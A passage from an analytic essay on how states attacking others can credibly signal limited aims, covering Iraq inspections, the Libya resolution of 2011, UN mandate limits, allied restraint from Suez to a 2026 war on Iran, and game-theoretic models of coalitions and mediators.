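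According to Pauly, the CIA judged in 2004 that Iraq's new disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time foreign governments took them as proof of how skilfully Iraq had deceived them. UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's methods of concealment and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam began telling his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before he broke with the inspectors in 1998, he told his advisers that Iraq had nothing left to hide, "not even one screw". He also expected that the United States would probably bomb him if he refused to negotiate.

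The recordings are better evidence of what Saddam believed than his speeches are, because in them he was not addressing a foreign audience. But his advisers had good reason not to tell him that he had brought the sanctions on himself. His disbelief grew as concessions went unrewarded, so it explains the refusal in 1998 better than the concealment in 1991. The CIA called the belief that Iraq would never receive a clean bill of health one factor in that refusal. Pauly accepts that the size of the American demand also mattered. By 1998 Washington openly wanted to remove Saddam, even though it needed his cooperation, and no promise about sanctions could have made his removal acceptable to him.

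The inspections also endangered Saddam directly. To find what he was hiding, inspectors asked to enter buildings that belonged to his personal security apparatus, and a list of former weapons sites could serve as a list of targets. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied on help from governments, including some that wanted him out of power. In January 1999, weeks after the American and British bombing, US officials told reporters that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq. An inspector can strengthen an assurance by certifying that the target has complied, but if the striker can also use the inspector's findings to choose what to strike, the target becomes more vulnerable each time it cooperates.

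### Resolution 1973 and the vote on Libya

By March 2011 an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi had turned into a civil war, and his forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. Paragraph 4 authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to "protect civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", but ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". The resolution also banned flights over Libya, demanded a ceasefire and supported mediation. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) contains the full text.

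The intervening states could decide which areas were under threat, and whether the threat came from an advancing column or from Gaddafi's whole system of command. The ban on occupation did not rule out air support for the rebels or the overthrow of the government. Paragraph 4 applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo the Council had imposed three weeks earlier, and some governments later read that word as permission to arm the rebels. States had to report what they did, and the Secretary-General had to brief the Council within seven days and then every month, but the states didn't need approval for the next phase of the campaign. The resolution had no end date. The Council said it was ready to review the measures at any time in light of Libya's compliance, but the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed a decision to lift them.

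Several Council members saw these gaps before the bombing began. According to the United Nations account of the 55-minute meeting, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits of the engagement would be. India objected that the Council was acting on very little clear information, and Brazil thought the measures went beyond the no-fly zone that the Arab League had requested. China had also asked questions without getting answers, but let the resolution pass out of regard for the Arab League and the African Union. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, warned that there might be only hours left to act.

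Gaddafi could already hear two different aims in that night's speeches. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, called the purpose clear and limited it to protecting civilians. Her German colleague, Peter Wittig, said the message to Gaddafi and his associates was that "their time is over [and] they must relinquish power immediately", although Germany had abstained because it feared a long war. The vote gave Gaddafi little reassurance either. Russia and China had let others act by abstaining, which was weaker evidence of limited aims than votes in favour would have been from governments so wary of Western power.

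### From Benghazi to the fall of Gaddafi

French, British and American forces began their attacks on 19 March and stopped the advance on Benghazi. An African Union committee had planned to fly to Libya the next day to start mediation, but could not get permission for the flight. NATO took command at the end of the month. On 10 April an African Union delegation reached Tripoli, and Gaddafi accepted its plan for a ceasefire and talks. The rebels rejected it the next day because it did not require him to leave, and NATO's air attacks on his forces gave them little reason to compromise.

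Later that week Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy published a joint newspaper article. They acknowledged that their mandate was to protect civilians, not to remove Gaddafi by force. But they added that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power, and that NATO had to continue its operations for as long as he remained. Under Resolution 1973, Gaddafi could in principle have ended the bombing by ending his attacks. The article made his departure a condition too, so a full retreat by his army would no longer have been enough. By the belief test, he had lost most of the benefit of holding back.

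The campaign widened over the following months. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels, France dropped weapons to them, and NATO bombed command centres in Tripoli. The rebels took the capital in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him. A week later, when the permanent members that had used the authorization no longer needed it, the Council voted unanimously to end it on 31 October.

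NATO denied that it had exceeded its mandate, saying it attacked forces and command posts that threatened civilians and did not target individuals. In April its foreign ministers had said the operation would continue until attacks on civilians ended, Gaddafi's troops returned to their bases and humanitarian aid had access. Gaddafi did not meet these conditions, and his troops had already broken a ceasefire he announced in March. The campaign's defenders concluded that civilians could not be safe while he ruled.

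Gaddafi's record made that conclusion plausible, but the conclusion also meant that no concession short of resignation could have satisfied the mandate. The conclusion is hard to test because Western governments did not press the rebels to accept the African Union's plan, so we don't know whether he would have kept a ceasefire under it.

Russia and China accused NATO of taking sides in a civil war and using the protection of civilians to change a government. Brazil's objection was more constructive. In November 2011 it proposed "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor how states interpreted and carried out its mandates. Russia and China could have vetoed Resolution 1973 in March, but once it was in force they could not end it without the consent of the countries doing the bombing.

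### Lessons that other governments drew from Libya

On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a European draft resolution that condemned the Syrian government's repression of protesters. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, told the Security Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Russia had other motives for protecting Syria, which bought its weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility, so its vote is poor evidence of the Libyan intervention's effect.

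South Africa's vote is better evidence, because South Africa had no comparable stake in Syria. It had supported Resolution 1973 hoping that states would implement its "letter and spirit" in full, but in October it abstained on Syria, along with India, Brazil and Lebanon. In February 2012, South Africa and India voted for another Syria draft, which stated that it authorized no use of force. Russia and China vetoed that one too. An explicit limit may have reassured governments whose main worry was a repeat of Libya, but it could not win over those with stronger reasons to refuse.

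Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's 2003 decision to give up its nuclear program as the result of a trick to disarm the country before invading it. Gaddafi had feared such a trick at the time of the decision. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Washington and London spent months persuading him that they did not intend to disarm him and then attack. Both governments bombed his forces in 2011, though over his treatment of the uprising rather than over weapons.

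North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices by 2011, and the war in Libya gave it a useful argument for keeping its nuclear weapons, so its statement does not show that the war changed its policy. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* treats Iran's decision as evidence that other assurances can outweigh a coercer's record of breaking its word.

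### Drafting limits into a mandate

The Council can keep control of an operation by approving it in stages, as it did in Bosnia. In August 1992 it authorized force to deliver humanitarian aid. It then banned military flights, but did not let states enforce the ban until March 1993. In June it extended the use of force to protecting safe areas. The operation grew, but at each stage the members that opposed a larger war had another chance to bargain or refuse. Lobel and Ratner also record the opposite complaint, from non-aligned states that thought the UN force interpreted its mandate too narrowly while Bosnia was under attack.

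Direct UN command offers less protection than it seems to. In Somalia the Council put the Secretary-General in charge of the force, and an independent commission still found that the force had overstepped its mandate. Reporting requirements can help other governments learn that a campaign is expanding, but under an open-ended mandate those governments can do little about it. Resolution 1973 required regular reports throughout the months when NATO's aims grew.

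A list of permitted targets would be easier to check than a general purpose. Commanders would resist it, because the state under attack could move its forces or weapons away from the listed sites. Even Lobel and Ratner, who want the Council to define objectives tightly, concede that many states would reject close limits on military methods as a threat to the operation's success. The closest Resolution 1973 came to such a limit was its ban on an occupation force. The intervening states did not occupy Libya, but they had no wish to, and the ban did not stop them from sending advisers.

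An expiry date reverses the effect of the veto, because the striker needs the other permanent members' consent to continue. Lobel and Ratner draw a parallel with American law, in which the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 remained a source of executive power for more than 25 years, and Congress responded with a statute that terminated such old emergencies. An expiry date can also make a campaign harder to win, because the target may hold out until the authority lapses. A striker that expects this may attack more heavily before the deadline.

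The Council set several such limits in the 1990s. In June 1994 it authorized France to protect civilians in Rwanda for two months, and the French force left on time. But the French prime minister, Édouard Balladur, had insisted on a short mission from the beginning, so the deadline mostly confirmed what his government wanted. When the Council authorized a NATO-led force in Bosnia in December 1995, it planned to decide after a year whether to continue. It has repeatedly renewed the authority for the international forces there. In 2021 Russia used the approaching deadline to have references to the international official who oversees the peace agreement removed from the renewal resolution, but the force stayed.

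Caron proposed instead that a resolution specify its own voting rule for ending the measures it created. A majority could then withdraw an authorization without facing a veto. One objection is that the Council would be evading the veto power that the Charter gives its permanent members. Lobel and Ratner answer that the veto is meant to stop the Council from acting against a great power's wishes, and that this reason does not apply when the Council wants to stop acting.

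The Council did change the usual effect of the veto in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under one clause, once triggered, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, and Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, though they refused to recognize it. The clause made it easier to resume pressure on Iran, and a similar one could make it easier to end a war. But a permanent member that planned to fight would have to accept such a clause in advance.

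The best example of an expiry date restraining a great power is Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The Security Council had authorized the American-led force there for limited periods, the last of which ended at the close of 2008. The Iraqi government did not want another renewal, so Washington needed a bilateral agreement to keep its troops in the country legally. The Bush administration signed one that November, promising to withdraw all of them by the end of 2011, and the Obama administration did so. The war's unpopularity in the United States made this concession easier. But the mandate's expiry gave Iraq leverage that an open-ended mandate would not have, because American forces needed Iraq's consent to stay.

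## How allies and coalition partners hold a striker back

Iraq gained leverage late in the war, but allies can have it before the first strike, because a striker may depend on their runways, airspace, troops or money. Allies can also withdraw that support during the war, unlike Council members who regret an open-ended mandate.

### When an allied veto reassures the target

A partner's veto can make a striker's promise of limited aims more credible, but only if the striker needs the partner, the target knows that the partner wants a smaller war than the striker might, and the target can see when the partner refuses.

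How much an ally's refusal hurts a striker depends on how much the striker needs that ally's help. If the striker would gain 30 by going further, and flying from another country would reduce that gain by 10, even a certain refusal does not stop it.

A partner does not have to be friendly to the target to want the use of force kept limited. A neighbour that fears retaliation may refuse its airspace as firmly as one that sympathizes with the target, but the fearful neighbour will keep refusing only while it still has something to lose. An ally that would welcome the fall of the target's government offers the target no protection, however badly the striker needs that ally's bases.

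Visibility is the hardest condition to meet because allies prefer to disagree in private. A partner's quiet refusal can stop an attack, but the target may credit its own threats and learn nothing about the partner.

It also matters what a partner receives for its help. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, the political scientist Scott Wolford treats military cooperation as a transaction. Joining a war is expensive, so partners expect something in return, such as money, influence over the spoils, or compromises over how to fight and what to demand. Only the compromises necessarily limit the war. A partner that joins for money tells the target little about the striker's aims, as does a bought vote in the Council.

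Wolford also finds that crises involving coalitions escalate and spread more often than those where states act alone, and that the coalitions' greater power does not fully explain the difference. States may seek partners mainly for the most dangerous disputes, so the pattern does not prove that partners cause wars. But it means a target cannot treat the mere existence of a coalition as a sign of restraint.

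### Wolford's trade-off between partners and resolve

A partner that insists on a small war can make the striker's threat less convincing. *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (Wolford 2014) models a state, the leader, that wants a concession from a target. The target does not know whether the leader is willing to fight for it. The leader could convince the target with a costly step, such as preparing an invasion instead of an air campaign, but a partner that will join only a small war might then leave. The leader may therefore have to choose between keeping its partner and showing its resolve.

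The invented payoffs below illustrate the choice for a leader who really is willing to fight. In this example, the target would mistake a mild threat for a bluff and reject it.

| What the leader does | Payoff against a weak target | Payoff against a strong target |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a mild threat, keeps the partner and fights | 65 | 35 |
| Makes a strong threat, loses the partner and wins the concession without war | 55 | 40 |
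| Makes a mild threat with no partner available and fights alone | 45 | 10 |

Against a weak target, the leader does best by keeping its partner, even though the mild threat this requires fails and war follows. Without a partner, it would have preferred a payoff of 55 to one of 45, made the strong threat and avoided the war. In *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, a summary of the model, Wolford writes that a leader may knowingly send a weak signal to keep its partner, and that the target's disbelief then leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

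Against a strong target, the leader prefers to give up the partner to make its threat believable. The target has reason to believe the threat because a leader unwilling to fight would hardly risk facing a strong enemy alone. That risk discourages bluffing, so the target is less tempted to reject a threat that turns out to be real, and war becomes less likely. Wolford concludes that coalitions may be more likely to fight weak targets than strong ones.

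The target in this model doubts whether the leader will fight at all, while the target of a limited strike doubts whether the striker will stop. Both have to judge from the same behaviour. Preparing only for air strikes suggests that the striker does not plan to occupy the country, but also that it may give up if the bombing fails. In this version of the assurance dilemma, the partner strengthens the striker's promise to stop but weakens its threat. The result for weak targets is more relevant here because great powers mostly strike much weaker states.

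Wolford's later model, *War and diplomacy on the world stage*, adds states that do not fight but can make a war harder to wage by opposing it. A state considering war can keep their support by showing restraint, but its enemy may then doubt that it is willing to fight. The prospect of opposition discourages risky bluffs when it would make war only modestly harder. If opposition would make war much harder, a state that is willing to fight may hide its resolve to keep diplomatic support, even when it could send a credible signal and avoid war. War is also more likely when third parties already believe that the state is generally restrained, perhaps because the enemy shares that belief and takes more risks.

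These results complicate the argument that an outsider is valuable because it can impose a heavy penalty. If a supporter's opposition would be ruinous, the striker may act more moderate than it is. The target then can't learn much from the striker's restraint about what it will do if the target refuses.

### American pressure at Suez in 1956

In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two armies and protect the canal. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields two days later. The declared aim was limited, but the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, also wanted to remove Nasser from power.

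The United States was Britain's closest ally but had no part in the Suez operation. Its leverage came from Britain's need for dollars, which the Bank of England had to spend to support sterling. The crisis set off heavy selling of the currency, and Britain's reserves fell by about $280 million in November. The canal's closure also left Britain short of oil, and it would have to pay for replacement supplies in dollars. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund or arrange emergency oil while Britain defied calls for a ceasefire.

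British and French troops landed on 5 and 6 November, and Eden accepted a ceasefire on the second day, while Egypt still held much of the canal. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, had told the cabinet that Britain had lost £100 million in a week. This was about three times the true figure, so the financial pressure worked partly because Macmillan overstated the losses, whether or not he meant to. The Soviet Union had also threatened Britain and France with rockets, and Eden's cabinet was divided, but financial need explains why Britain then withdrew completely. In December, after Britain promised to leave, the United States backed a $1.3 billion package from the International Monetary Fund.

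France had fewer immediate financial worries than Britain and wanted to continue for longer, but its troops served under a British commander in a joint operation, and it could not easily go on alone. The measure that stopped Britain therefore stopped France too. It could not by itself make Israel withdraw, because Israel did not depend on sterling. Israeli forces stayed in parts of Egypt until March 1957, when they left under separate American pressure.

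Suez shows how much an indispensable ally can restrain a striker, but it is weaker evidence that this restraint reassures the target. Nasser could see the United States voting against its allies at the United Nations, yet he still blocked the canal with sunken ships and prepared for guerrilla war. American pressure took effect only after the landings, and he could not have known beforehand that it would be enough. Later targets of British force could learn more from Suez, because it showed that Britain could not sustain a war of this size against American opposition.

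### The detour to Libya in 1986

In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a West Berlin nightclub that American soldiers used. Some of the bombers flew from bases in England, and the direct route crossed France. France and Spain refused to let them through, so they flew around the Iberian peninsula and into the Mediterranean over the Strait of Gibraltar. The raid went ahead, but the detour added well over 1,000 miles each way, and tankers refuelled the bombers repeatedly on a round trip of 13 to 14 hours.

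Britain had more influence over the targets because the bombers used its territory. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher asked the Americans to justify the raid as self-defence and to attack sites connected with terrorism. The Americans still bombed Muammar Gaddafi's residential compound in Tripoli. To Libya, this looked very much like an attempt to kill its leader.

France's refusal to open its airspace was also poor evidence that it wanted a smaller operation. According to press reports soon afterwards, French officials would have preferred a larger one, capable of threatening Gaddafi's hold on power. Italy had opposed the raid, but Libya still retaliated by firing two missiles towards the Italian island of Lampedusa, which housed an American navigation station.

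### Allied target review in Kosovo

Partners had far more control in NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo. The alliance began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians and make President Slobodan Milošević accept an international force there. All nineteen members had to agree on the overall plan, and the campaign depended on bases in Italy and on other allies' airspace. NATO planned to bomb air defences first, then military forces in and around Kosovo, and to attack the rest of the country only with further approval. President Bill Clinton said on the first night that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight.

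Governments also reviewed individual targets. Sensitive ones went to Washington and often to London and Paris, where ministers and lawyers considered civilian casualties and political effects. France objected to attacks on some bridges and on targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics. President Jacques Chirac later claimed credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Britain applied its own legal tests to targets for American bombers that took off from Britain.

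The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) that the need to keep the alliance together led commanders to depart from American military doctrine. That doctrine calls for clear objectives and decisive force from the start. Many participants believed that the departures had lengthened the war, increased the damage to Yugoslavia and exposed allied forces to greater risk. American officers who disliked the restrictions had reason to blame them, and a heavier opening attack might have split the alliance and deprived it of the Italian bases. But the finding is a serious objection to the idea that allied restraint automatically protects the target, because a longer, gradually widening campaign can do more harm than a short one.

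The review also did not cover some strikes, because the United States planned missions by its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles through a separate national channel. France complained afterwards that part of the war had escaped NATO's control. A target state that counted on French objections to limit the bombing could not know how much of it was open to those objections.

The evidence suggests Belgrade took the early restraint as weakness. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister, recalled Milošević telling him before the war that he was ready to walk over corpses and the West was not. In *The Conflict over Kosovo* (2001), Stephen Hosmer of the research organization RAND concludes that Milošević expected a short, limited bombing campaign and thought allied unity would break. This resembles Wolford's case of a weak target that doubts a moderated threat. A stronger threat might still have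 failed, since giving up control of Kosovo endangered Milošević's own position.

Scholars have disagreed about why Milošević gave in, a dispute Byman and Waxman discuss in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*. Hosmer gives most weight to Milošević's fear of much heavier bombing if he refused the terms he received in early June. By then, the allies were still united and were attacking power supplies and other targets in Serbia itself, Russia was urging him to settle, and NATO was openly discussing an invasion.

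The terms had also become more limited. An earlier proposal would have given NATO troops free movement throughout Yugoslavia, but the June agreement confined the international force to Kosovo, put the province under UN administration and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty. These narrower terms made it easier for Milošević to stop, although the limits on the bombing had encouraged him to hold out.

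### Bases and airspace in the 2026 war against Iran

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, many American partners had publicly promised to stay out. *West Asian Allies Reject Use of Territory for US Strikes on Iran*, a report by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News that draws on Newsweek, lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Turkey among the states that had signalled opposition. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman directly assured Iran's president that no attack would use Saudi territory or airspace. But satellite images also showed more American aircraft at bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan, so Iran could not tell whether the refusals were real.

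Britain refused to let the United States use its bases for the opening strikes. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* reports concern that helping could make Britain complicit in an unlawful act. Britain could have refused for that reason without wanting a smaller war. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Wary of wider conflict, European allies stress they didn’t join Iran strikes* (2026) thought that British leaders would also like to see the Iranian regime gone.

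Prime Minister Keir Starmer changed course on 1 March, after Iran had fired missiles and drones at states across the region. He allowed the use of British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or on their launchers (UK Government, 2026). The next day he told Parliament, in another statement published by the UK Government, that Britain had not joined the American offensive. The House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* records that on 20 March the government extended the permission to missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the policy in July, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran*. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Approves Continued US Use of British Bases for Some Defensive Strikes*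 notes that his office had not publicly confirmed this.

The British condition probably affected what bombers based in England did. In RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), the airpower researcher Christoph Bergs expected them to fly a modest number of missions, mostly against long-range missile forces. The condition did not limit aircraft flying from elsewhere. The permitted targets also gave Iran little reassurance, because a striker with unlimited aims would want to destroy the same missiles first. Iran rejected the distinction and, according to Drone Wars UK (2026), described the use of British bases as participation in aggression.

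Spain refused publicly and more completely. Fifteen American aircraft had left the bases at Rota and Morón by 2 March, and at least seven of them landed in Germany, according to flight-tracking maps cited in ARY News' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). Later that month Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, and on 30 March his defence minister confirmed that Spain had also closed its airspace to such flights.

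The Aviationist (2026) reports that the United States had considered basing bombers at Morón, from which they could have flown a fairly direct route through the Mediterranean. It sent them to Fairford in England instead, which added many hours to each mission. Some flew over France and others around Portugal. B-2 bombers from Missouri still passed through the Strait of Gibraltar, where international law guarantees transit. The campaign showed no sign of slowing in the war's fifth week.

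Other European governments set narrower limits. Turkey refused the use of its Incirlik base for strikes, and France required American aircraft at its bases to keep to defensive tasks, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Още един член на НАТО отказа достъп на американски военни*. UNITED24 Media also reports that France restricted flights carrying weapons. At the end of March, Italy refused to let bombers land at Sigonella in Sicily. The official reason, according to L'Orient Today, was that Washington had neither requested clearance nor consulted the Italian military. A procedural refusal like this can avoid a quarrel, but it leaves the target unsure whether the ally would approve a properly filed request.

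Spain's policy changed the routes and made the campaign less convenient, but there is no evidence that it removed a class of targets or shortened the bombing. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, found that European political dissent had largely failed to constrain operations. Germany and Portugal kept important bases open, and the United States could use them alongside long-range bombers and forces in the Middle East.

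The clearest case of a partner stopping an American operation came during a ceasefire. On 3 May Trump announced Project Freedom, a mission to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran was blocking. The announcement surprised and angered Saudi leaders, according to an NBC News report cited in Ynet's *Project Freedom halted after Saudi Arabia suspended US use*. They refused to let American aircraft use Prince Sultan Air Base or Saudi airspace for the mission. Two American officials said in the account relayed by The Jerusalem Post that Trump called the crown prince but could not change his mind. Trump ended the operation within days.

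RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, notes that the administration gave a different reason for suspending Project Freedom: progress in its talks with Iran. The New Arab's *Did Saudi Arabia force Trump to suspend 'Project Freedom'* (2026) describes the Saudi step as a warning that access could end, not a suspension already in force. According to New Lines Magazine, only two ships passed through on the first day, so the mission was also going badly. Even so, the timing and the failed call make Saudi influence likely. The Americans needed aircraft close to the strait to protect the ships, and bombers from Missouri could not replace them.

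Later in May, Trump said he had postponed a strike on Iran because Saudi, Emirati and Qatari leaders had asked him to, according to IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US*. He may have wanted to wait anyway and found their request a convenient explanation. The fighting resumed in July after the ceasefire collapsed, so the Gulf states had at most delayed a wider campaign.

### How Iran treated the states that refused

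Iran did not reward most of the promises countries made to stay out of the war. By late July it had struck fourteen countries, many of them friendly to it before the war (Grinstein 2026, *Iran has struck 14 Middle Eastern nations since the war began*). In August Ali Abdollahi, the chief of staff of its armed forces, said that host countries could hardly be unaware of so many American aircraft, especially tankers, at bases in the region. He warned that any assistance counted as taking part in the American operation, according to CNA's *Iran warns Gulf countries against helping US after UAE cuts trade ties*.

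Abdollahi was trying to frighten the Gulf states into doing more, so his words may overstate Iran's disbelief. Iran also had reasons to attack its neighbours even if it believed them, because they hosted American forces and damage to their economies put pressure on Washington. But his point about the tankers was reasonable. Tankers don't drop bombs, so a host can claim that no attack was launched from its territory even while tankers based there make attacks possible.

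Iran kept trying to influence governments farther away. In July its foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, urged Bulgaria to reconsider its decision to temporarily host American aircraft, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Araqchi presses European counterparts over use of bases in US operations* (2026). Tehran evidently thought American access to bases mattered, even if it did not trust every government that claimed to deny it.

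By retaliating, a target can destroy the restraint it would like to rely on. Britain kept its bases out of the first attack and opened them a day later, after Iranian missiles and drones had threatened its personnel and allies. CNA also mentions media reports that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain struck Iran in response to its attacks, though they have mostly denied it. Saudi Arabia's refusal in May shows that a state under attack may still want to prevent a larger war, but Iran risked turning a reluctant partner into another striker by hitting it.

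### Partners the striker can do without

The cases differ mainly in how easily the striker could replace what the partner withheld. Britain had no quick substitute for American financial support in 1956, and the United States had no good substitute for Saudi airspace over the Gulf in May 2026. The bombers of 1986 and March 2026 could go around the countries that refused them. A longer flight makes each attack more demanding, but a striker that expects a large gain will accept that.

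A refusal can also fail to restrain a striker because it comes too late or affects too little of the plan. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament declined to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, despite an offer of billions of dollars in aid. The United States attacked from Kuwait instead and removed Saddam Hussein within weeks. The Turkish vote met two of the conditions for reassurance, since Turkey wanted less than Washington and refused in public, but the invasion did not depend on Turkish territory.

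A striker that can replace a partner may also punish it for refusing. *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (WYSU, 2026) describes how Spain's decision worsened its feud with Trump, and IBTimes UK cites a report in The Telegraph that Washington pressed Burnham to keep British bases open. If the target expects such pressure to work, it will give less weight to the partner's future refusals. An ally's veto is strongest when the ally can withstand the striker's anger, as the United States easily could at Suez.

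A promise of limited aims that depends on keeping a coalition together cannot easily outlast the coalition, and some indispensable partners leave once the immediate danger has passed. The Arab members of the 1991 coalition gave the United States a reason not to occupy Iraq, but they had less influence over American policy after Kuwait was free.

### Two strikers and one promise

A partner with wider aims than the striker can keep fighting after the striker stops. Business Today's *West Asia war* reports that in November 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called for eliminating the Iranian threat "once and for all". Months earlier, the United States had shifted its stated goals towards nuclear talks and reopening the strait. Spanish and British limits on American bombers did not restrict Israel's air force.

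A target facing two strikers has to believe that both have limited aims before it will hold back. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that each does, and the two chances are independent. The chance that both do is then 64%, just below the two thirds needed in the earlier belief test, so the target fights back even though it would have trusted either striker alone. It has even less reason to hold back if one striker could draw the other back in by provoking a new round of retaliation.

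In June 2025 the United States told Tehran that it planned no further strikes, but Israel kept bombing until a ceasefire two days later. When the ceasefire began to break down, Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and after a call between the two leaders Israel limited its attack to a radar site. Washington briefly met all three conditions for a useful veto over its ally: Israel depended on American support, Trump wanted the war to end, and Iran could read his demand. Eight months later Trump's aims were no longer more limited than Israel's, and the two countries attacked Iran together.

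## What neutral intermediaries can and cannot vouch for

A neutral state can carry the striker's promise to the target and say whether it believes the promise. It cannot hold the striker back as a needed ally can, because it supplies no bases or troops that it could withdraw.

### Delivering, confirming and endorsing a promise

An intermediary can deliver a promise unaltered, confirm that the attacker's leader approved it, or endorse it as sincere. People often call all three mediation, but each has its own requirements.

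Delivering a message requires access to both governments, secure equipment and discretion. Delivery fails if the message leaks or arrives late, or if a diplomat softens a phrase that might offend. An experienced foreign ministry can solve most of these problems.

Confirmation is harder because the intermediary has to know who really decides. In May 2003 Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, faxed Washington an outline of a broad settlement between Iran and the United States, and reported that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, accepted most of it. The Bush administration did not pursue it. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said officials could not tell which parts came from Iran and which from the ambassador. Some of his colleagues did not want to bargain with Iran at all, so they may have welcomed the doubt. But Guldimann had done more than deliver a message,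 which gave Washington a reason to discount it.

Doubt about whether the striker's leader approved a promise of limited aims can decide whether the target holds back. Suppose the target would put the chance of limited aims at 0.8 if it knew the leader had approved the promise, and at zero if it knew the leader had not. If it sees only a 0.75 chance that the leader approved, its belief in limited aims falls to 0.6, below the two thirds it needs to hold back. An intermediary that could confirm the leader's approval would restore that belief to 0.8 without vouching for the leader's sincerity.

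To vouch for a strike's limited aims, an intermediary must know the striker's plans and have a reason to be honest about them. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that experienced diplomats who know the combatants well make better mediators, because combatants have incentives to mislead them. But a well-informed intermediary may still prefer to say whatever keeps the peace.

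Many intermediaries avoid endorsing either side's claims. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil installations in September 2019, the Swiss foreign minister said he had passed messages between the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, and his Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif. According to the news service Swissinfo, he would not speculate about who was behind the attacks. He would have lost the trust of one of the governments he was serving if he had made a judgement either way.

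### When a listener should believe a mediator

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has modelled two kinds of information that a mediator might provide. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), a mediator tells one side how willing its opponent is to fight. That side then decides how much to concede, and the opponent either accepts the offer or goes to war.

The values in Kydd's diagrams show why honesty is difficult for a mediator. The listener holds 60% of a disputed good but would have only a 40% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 0.3. The mediator's evidence about the opponent is right 60% of the time. Suppose that evidence suggests the opponent does not want to fight. If the mediator reports this and is believed, the formulas in Kydd's appendix imply that the listener will offer a settlement that leaves it 50% of the good, with a 20% risk of war. If the mediator lies and says the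 opponent is ready to fight, the listener will keep only about 42%, but the risk of war falls to about 3%.

A mediator that cares only about avoiding war will therefore always describe the opponent as ready to fight. The listener can work this out and will ignore the warning, even when it is true. With these values, and if war would also reduce the mediator's payoff by 0.3, the mediator is honest only if it cares about the disputed good between 78% and 138% as much as the listener does. Above that range, it would hide evidence that the opponent was ready to fight, to prevent a concession.

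Kydd's examples are the Falklands crisis of 1982 and the Kosovo war of 1999. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent word to the Argentine leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to believe it even if it were false. Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously, and Milošević gave way. Kydd credits Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he notes a rival view that Moscow had stopped backing Milošević by then. NATO had also narrowed its terms, so the case supports the model only modestly.

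A promise to stop raises a different doubt. The target already knows that the striker will fight, but not whether it will take advantage of the target's restraint. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) models this problem as one of trust between two players who can each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. If one player cooperates while the other defects, the cooperator loses a and the defector gains b. A player is trustworthy if its b is no more than 1, because it then gains nothing by exploiting a partner who cooperates. The mediator has some evidence about each player's trustworthiness and reports on it to the other player.

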